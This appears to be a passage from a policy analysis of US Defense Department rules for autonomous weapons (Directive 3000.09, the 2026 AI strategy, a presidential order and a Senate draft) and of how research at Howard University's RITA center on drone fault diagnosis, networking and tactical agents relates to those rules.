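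Some of these are much easier to check than others. A tester can find out whether an off switch works, but two reviewers might reasonably disagree about whether an officer used "appropriate" care.

The department published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in 2022 to put the principles into practice. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the plan. The plan has 64 lines of effort, meant to produce the tools, processes and resources for applying the principles at each stage of an AI system's life. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) provides policy and guidance, while the services and agencies do most of the work.

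GAO found that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete as of April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In February, the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten positions, and the council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organizing meetings. They also acknowledged that AI projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

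These problems began before the department changed its approach to AI in January 2026, so the new strategy cannot explain all of them.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth set out the new approach in a January 9 memorandum, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He called for an "AI-first" military, put speed ahead of most other concerns, and told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

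The paragraph on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It rejects AI models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful uses.

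The 2026 paragraph is about political bias in models and restrictions imposed by suppliers, whereas the 2020 principles address whether AI works reliably and whether people understand it and can stop it. Of the five principles, only the one on bias overlaps much with the 2026 paragraph.

The strategy does not mention or repeal the principles, and the 2023 directive still requires weapons to follow them. In October, GAO still described responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the principles. But the memorandum requires the CDAO to align all existing AI policy with the new strategy, which could eventually mean rewriting the 2022 plan.

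The strategy could also affect weapons reviews by creating a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not in statute. It lists testing and certification among the areas in which the department must remove "blockers". The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, but because the directive is department policy and not a statute, the board might be able to waive parts of it, including parts that the deputy secretary's waiver does not cover.

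Some people think safeguards and speed are compatible. Owen Daniels of CSET told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, because good testing helps ensure that systems work as intended and that operators know the systems' limits. The department made a similar argument in its 2022 plan, that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it.

### The order to update the directive

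On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews after that, because AI is changing so quickly. The memorandum does not specify which rules should change, but the new version must be consistent with its general policy. That policy calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which is close to the older principle that AI should be governable. The memorandum also tells agencies to prioritize research on all four properties.

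The deadline fell on September 3. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the department had issued the update, and the 2023 directive was still the latest publicly known version. The department could have revised the directive without publishing the new version. It must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice is not necessarily public.

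Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the deadline in a letter to Hegseth a week after the order (Gallego 2026). He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that if an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might stop US forces from using its bases or airspace. This would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. In six questions, he asked, among other things, whether the department had studied this possibility and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

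Gallego treated the 2023 rules as worth protecting, but Human Rights Watch (2023) had called them an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. This criticism has some basis, since the rules don't specify how much human judgment is enough and one official can waive the senior reviews. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US government does not support a ban, and argued in 2018 that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians. That may be true of a weapon that works as intended, so the argument depends heavily on how well the weapons are tested.

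Another criticism is that the directive focuses too much on the drone or missile. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the department should treat the software behind an attack as a weapon system in its own right. This software combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. CSIS wants the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to include it. CSIS also wants the military to build the software into its doctrine, tactics and training, and to work more closely with industry.

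The present definitions leave room for doubt here. If a program picks a target and an officer approves it in seconds before passing it to a drone, the drone counts as semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the target. The program itself might fall outside the directive altogether because it is not a weapon. The January strategy makes this a practical question, since one of its projects is to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the department to tighten its definitions, but would keep the existing framework.

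Congress may settle some of this. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 10, five days after the president's order. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the requirement for human judgment and the existing review process into law. To meet the human judgment requirement, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

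The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate Senate bill, it would not ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and was not trying to slow the department down. But if these provisions became law, the department could no longer remove the reviews by rewriting its own directive. The provisions might be harder to enforce, because the draft gives much of the responsibility for testing to the department's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

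### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The committee's draft also called for a military command for robotics and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced his own plan for one, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on September 30. The command would bring the military's scattered drone programs under a four-star headquarters and speed up the adoption of large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memorandum set the first deadlines for the command. The department plans to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command ready for initial operations by October 1. A new combatant command of this kind needs authorization from Congress. If Congress does not act, the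 secretary can delegate his existing authorities, according to the memorandum.

It is not yet clear how the command would fit into the weapons reviews. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying its own weapons. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior approval. Under the directive, other combatant commands are mainly users, who must operate each weapon within the limits of its approval. A command that both bought and used autonomous weapons would need both sets of duties, so the update to the directive would probably have to add it by name.

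## What RITA's research contributes to meeting those rules

Directive 3000.09 binds the department's services, agencies and offices, so Howard University has no direct duties under it. The Air Force must follow the directive, and would have to apply it to any weapon it built with RITA's work. The Air Force could also write some of the directive's requirements into a task order, and RITA's contract would then require it to meet them.

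RITA's work would probably reach a weapon through the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its directorates send RITA research requirements, and RITA replies with recommendations and solutions, according to Sprague. The chief scientist of the Munitions Directorate welcomed RITA's researchers to Eglin in 2024, but Sprague does not name any weapon that uses their results.

RITA could also help without working on a particular weapon. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees research priorities for autonomy in weapons, including new ways to test them. RITA's 2025 brief lists testing and evaluation as a service and the under secretary's office as a partner.

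### When the directive would apply

Suppose RITA writes software that lets a drone plan its own route around obstacles. The directive does not apply if the Air Force installs the software on an unarmed cargo drone. But if the drone selects and attacks targets, the software becomes part of a weapon system, and testers would have to check, among other things, that it does not take the weapon outside the area the commander intended.

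The table applies the directive's definitions to RITA's six areas of interest.

| Area | Does the directive apply? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Depends on whether the platform is armed | No: a map built from unarmed drones' reports. Yes: software on an armed drone that points out targets to its operator |
| Cognitive workload | Depends on whether the platform is armed | No: a display for managing cargo drones. Yes: a display for choosing an armed drone's targets |
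| Force protection | Yes, if the system uses force | No: a sensor that warns of incoming drones. Yes: a gun that automatically shoots them down |
| Cyber defense | No | Software that finds intruders on a network, however autonomous |
| Logistics | No, unless the vehicle is armed | A self-driving supply truck |
| Mobility | Depends on whether the platform is armed | The route-planning software above |

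Force protection is the area most likely to involve weapons. The Dig describes this work as "advanced defensive autonomy strategies", which could mean either warning systems or guns. A jammer that automatically disables enemy drones would also come under the directive, although it might not need senior review. The directive most clearly excludes cyber defense, but its testing rules still cover a weapon's own cybersecurity.

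### What a causal explanation is

RITA's most relevant published research is on explaining what autonomous systems do. Its publication list includes three 2026 papers by Atul Rawal, a senior researcher at the center, and N. Ahmed. They cover causal learning and explainable AI for tactical autonomy, situational awareness in uncrewed aircraft, and trustworthy mission autonomy. The list marks all three "to appear" and gives only their titles and venues. A fourth paper, by Rawal alone, explains the causal method and tests it on flight data.

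Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing why a model produced a particular output, often by ranking the inputs that influenced it most. Such a ranking can describe the model accurately and still mislead people about cause and effect. For example, a model might predict engine failure mainly from low airspeed because it has learned that the two go together. The ranking would then put low airspeed first, but a failing engine slows an aircraft down, so the low airspeed could be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

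A causal explanation identifies what would have changed the outcome. If flying faster would have prevented the failure, low airspeed was a cause. If the engine would have failed anyway, it was not. Rawal (2026), in *Causal Learning for Fault and Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, uses a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate three kinds of question:

- Association: which readings usually accompany an engine failure?
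- Intervention: what happens to the engine if the operator reduces the throttle?
- Counterfactual: would the engine have kept running on this flight if the operator had reduced the throttle earlier?

Most machine learning deals with association. Answering the other two questions requires experiments or extra assumptions, because the same flight records can fit several causes.

Rawal was working on this approach before RITA had published anything. In *Robust, fair, and trustworthy artificial reasoning systems via quantitative causal learning*, Rawal, Raglin and colleagues (2023) estimated average treatment effects, meaning the average difference that deliberately changing one variable makes to an outcome. They compared the variables that had causal effects with those identified using explainable AI. If a model relies heavily on a variable with no causal effect, it may have learned a coincidence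 or a bias. One of the paper's aims was to detect bias, which the department's "equitable" principle also calls for.

### The test on a drone's engine failure

Rawal's 2026 test used ALFA, a public collection of sensor and control data from real flights of uncrewed aircraft. Rawal chose one flight with a controlled engine failure, matched the readings by time, and labeled each moment as before or after the failure.

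Rawal then used the PC algorithm, a standard method named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, to look for causal links. The algorithm tests whether two variables are still statistically related after accounting for others. For instance, throttle and airspeed are related, but if throttle affects airspeed only through thrust, the relationship should disappear once thrust is known, and the algorithm then removes the direct link between them. Rawal used a 5 percent significance level, removed from the final diagram any links that violated physical laws, and used knowledge of flight to help interpret the direction of the remaining links.

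The diagram has 18 variables. Its main chain runs from throttle to thrust, airspeed, lift, altitude and finally engine failure. Another arrow runs from the aircraft's stability in roll and yaw to engine failure. Rawal concludes that such diagrams could show operators, in time to intervene, which part of an aircraft is deteriorating.

This flight is weak evidence for that conclusion. The engine failure was deliberate, so low altitude did not cause it. The more natural order is that the engine stops and the aircraft then loses speed and height. Every moment after the failure has the failure label, so low altitude and engine failure would appear together in the data even if the arrow between them pointed the wrong way. Rawal acknowledges that the algorithm cannot always determine an arrow's direction, since several diagrams can fit the same data.

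Other links partly reflect how Rawal calculated the variables. The data did not include direct measurements of thrust or lift, so Rawal estimated them:

- thrust = 0.5 × throttle signal + 0.5 × commanded airspeed
- lift = measured airspeed² × sine of the pitch angle

A link from throttle to thrust is therefore unsurprising. The thrust estimate is also flawed in practice because it depends only on commands, so it would stay high if the engine died with the throttle open.

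Rawal calls the work a preliminary proof of concept and warns that it covers one failure on one aircraft configuration, with no record of influences such as wind or sensor drift. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rate and does not compare the method with an ordinary fault detector. It therefore argues but does not yet show that causal methods work better than correlation.

The closest match in the directive is the requirement that weapon interfaces give operators transparent feedback on the system's status. An accurate diagnosis of a fault would provide better feedback than an alarm alone. But the interface must also be easy for trained operators to understand, and Rawal did not test the diagram with any operators. A useful experiment would give some operators a causal diagnosis and others a standard alarm, then compare how quickly and correctly they responded.

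The match with traceability is looser, because that principle requires personnel to understand the AI itself, while Rawal's diagram explains the behavior of an aircraft. Other engineers can check the analysis because the data and formulas are public, but this does not make an AI targeting system easier to audit. Judging by their titles, the papers with Ahmed may come closer to explaining AI decisions.

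### A gateway for drone networks

Operators can stop a drone remotely only if their command reaches it. In 2025, Ronald Langrin and Jeremy Blackstone of RITA published a paper on a gateway that connects two kinds of drone network. Their 2026 paper, *A Unified Naming and Addressing Scheme for Hybrid DTN/NDN Communication Protocols*, describes the gateway's parts and adds a common way of naming data.

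A delay-tolerant network stores messages until a connection becomes available, which is useful if a drone flies behind a hill. In a named-data network, a device requests data by name and can get it from any device that has a copy. The gateway translates between the two, so neither network has to change its protocols.

Langrin and Blackstone simulated 50 devices, half on each network, with a 5 percent failure rate. Messages took about 0.3 seconds on average within either network and close to one second between them. All messages within the delay-tolerant network arrived. About 96 percent arrived both within the named-data network and between the two networks, so the gateway did not seem to lose many messages.

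This work could help with the rule that a weapon must stop or ask an operator for input if it cannot keep an attack within the intended limits, since asking requires a connection. But Langrin and Blackstone did not test stop commands, real radios or a jammer. An enemy would also try to block the most important messages, which is harder to withstand than a fixed failure rate. Storing messages could also delay a stop command until after the attack, so a weapon would need a rule for what to do while it waited.

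### Research closer to combat

Some of RITA's other work has a more obvious military use. In *From Rules to Reasoning*, Straford, Reliford and Milligan (2026) had AI agents control simulated drones in three-on-three games of capture the flag. The first agents followed fixed rules, and later ones learned by trial and error and had a memory of earlier play. The abstract reports "measurable gains" in coordination, adaptability and tactical effectiveness, but gives no figures. The next version is meant to discover strategies for itself.

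A game is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. But if the Air Force put such agents on armed drones, their ability to invent strategies would make the drones harder to test. The directive requires testers to analyze unanticipated behavior, which would include strategies that nobody planned. Updated agents might also need new senior approval if their algorithms had changed enough. RITA could contribute by developing ways to find dangerous strategies before deployment, but the abstract is mainly about making the agents more capable.

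The game was one of the topics at a symposium that RITA and the Air Force Research Laboratory organized in April 2026. The program in RITA's *Advances in AI-Enabled Tactical Autonomy* also lists a talk by Charles Milligan, one of the game's developers, on the limits of a dataset for recognizing targets in radar images. His talk could be more relevant to the directive than the work on engine faults, because a weapon that misidentifies vehicles can attack the wrong ones. Other talks covered interception, people's understanding of language models' outputs, and ethics in autonomous systems. Some speakers were from outside RITA, so the program shows the center's interests better than its results.

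### What RITA and the Air Force say about the rules

Some of the Air Force's stated goals overlap with the department's rules. According to the overview of its 2022 call for proposals, reprinted by SAM Daily, military uses of autonomy "require predictable behavior and strong assurance", which is close to the principle that AI should be reliable. In his slides, Coleman said the education programs should raise awareness of ethical and safety risks. A stated aim of the 2026 symposium was to define "ethical, explainability, and assurance frameworks", and Rawal connects causal learning with the department's interest in explainable AI.

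But neither the overview nor the slides mentions Directive 3000.09 or the AI Ethical Principles. Both policies already existed in 2022, so the Air Force could have asked bidders to show how their research would help meet them. Rawal's paper and the 2026 gateway paper don't mention either policy. The connections drawn above between these studies and the rules on status displays, operator input and unanticipated behavior are therefore inferences, not the researchers' stated aims.

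None of the studies with published details tests how much control people keep over the use of force, and all of them fall well short of the directive's standard of realistic trials against an adaptive enemy. That is normal for early research, but a weapons program would still have to do most of the testing.

### A short and mixed publication list

RITA's own list has only five papers and three conference presentations. Half of the eight concern brain signals:

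- a numerical method for simulating brain activity
- two presentations on using brain recordings to study Parkinson's disease
- a presentation comparing the brain's response to music tuned to 432 and 440 hertz

Researchers can use brain signals to measure mental workload, one of RITA's areas of interest, but the titles of these studies do not suggest that they measured it. The list also leaves out Rawal's solo paper, the gateway follow-up and the paper on the drone game, all from the 2026 symposium.

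RITA's age partly explains this. Its contract began in 2023, and Sprague described the April 2024 visit to Eglin as the start of joint projects with the laboratory. Two years is not long to plan, carry out and publish research, though this explains the length of the list better than its subjects.

The Air Force also wanted RITA to build research capacity at HBCUs, and a presentation by researchers at Tougaloo College can serve that goal even if it has nothing to do with weapons. The training could eventually help the department meet the directive too, since the department needs people who can test autonomous weapons and some of RITA's students may go on to do that work.

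RITA may have done relevant work that it has not published. The 2025 brief reported more than 25 active projects, far more than the list suggests, and mentioned classified research facilities. The Air Force also reviews some papers before release, including the 2026 gateway paper. Some of the unpublished work could be closer to weapons than anything on the list, but some projects may be unfinished or unrelated to the directive.
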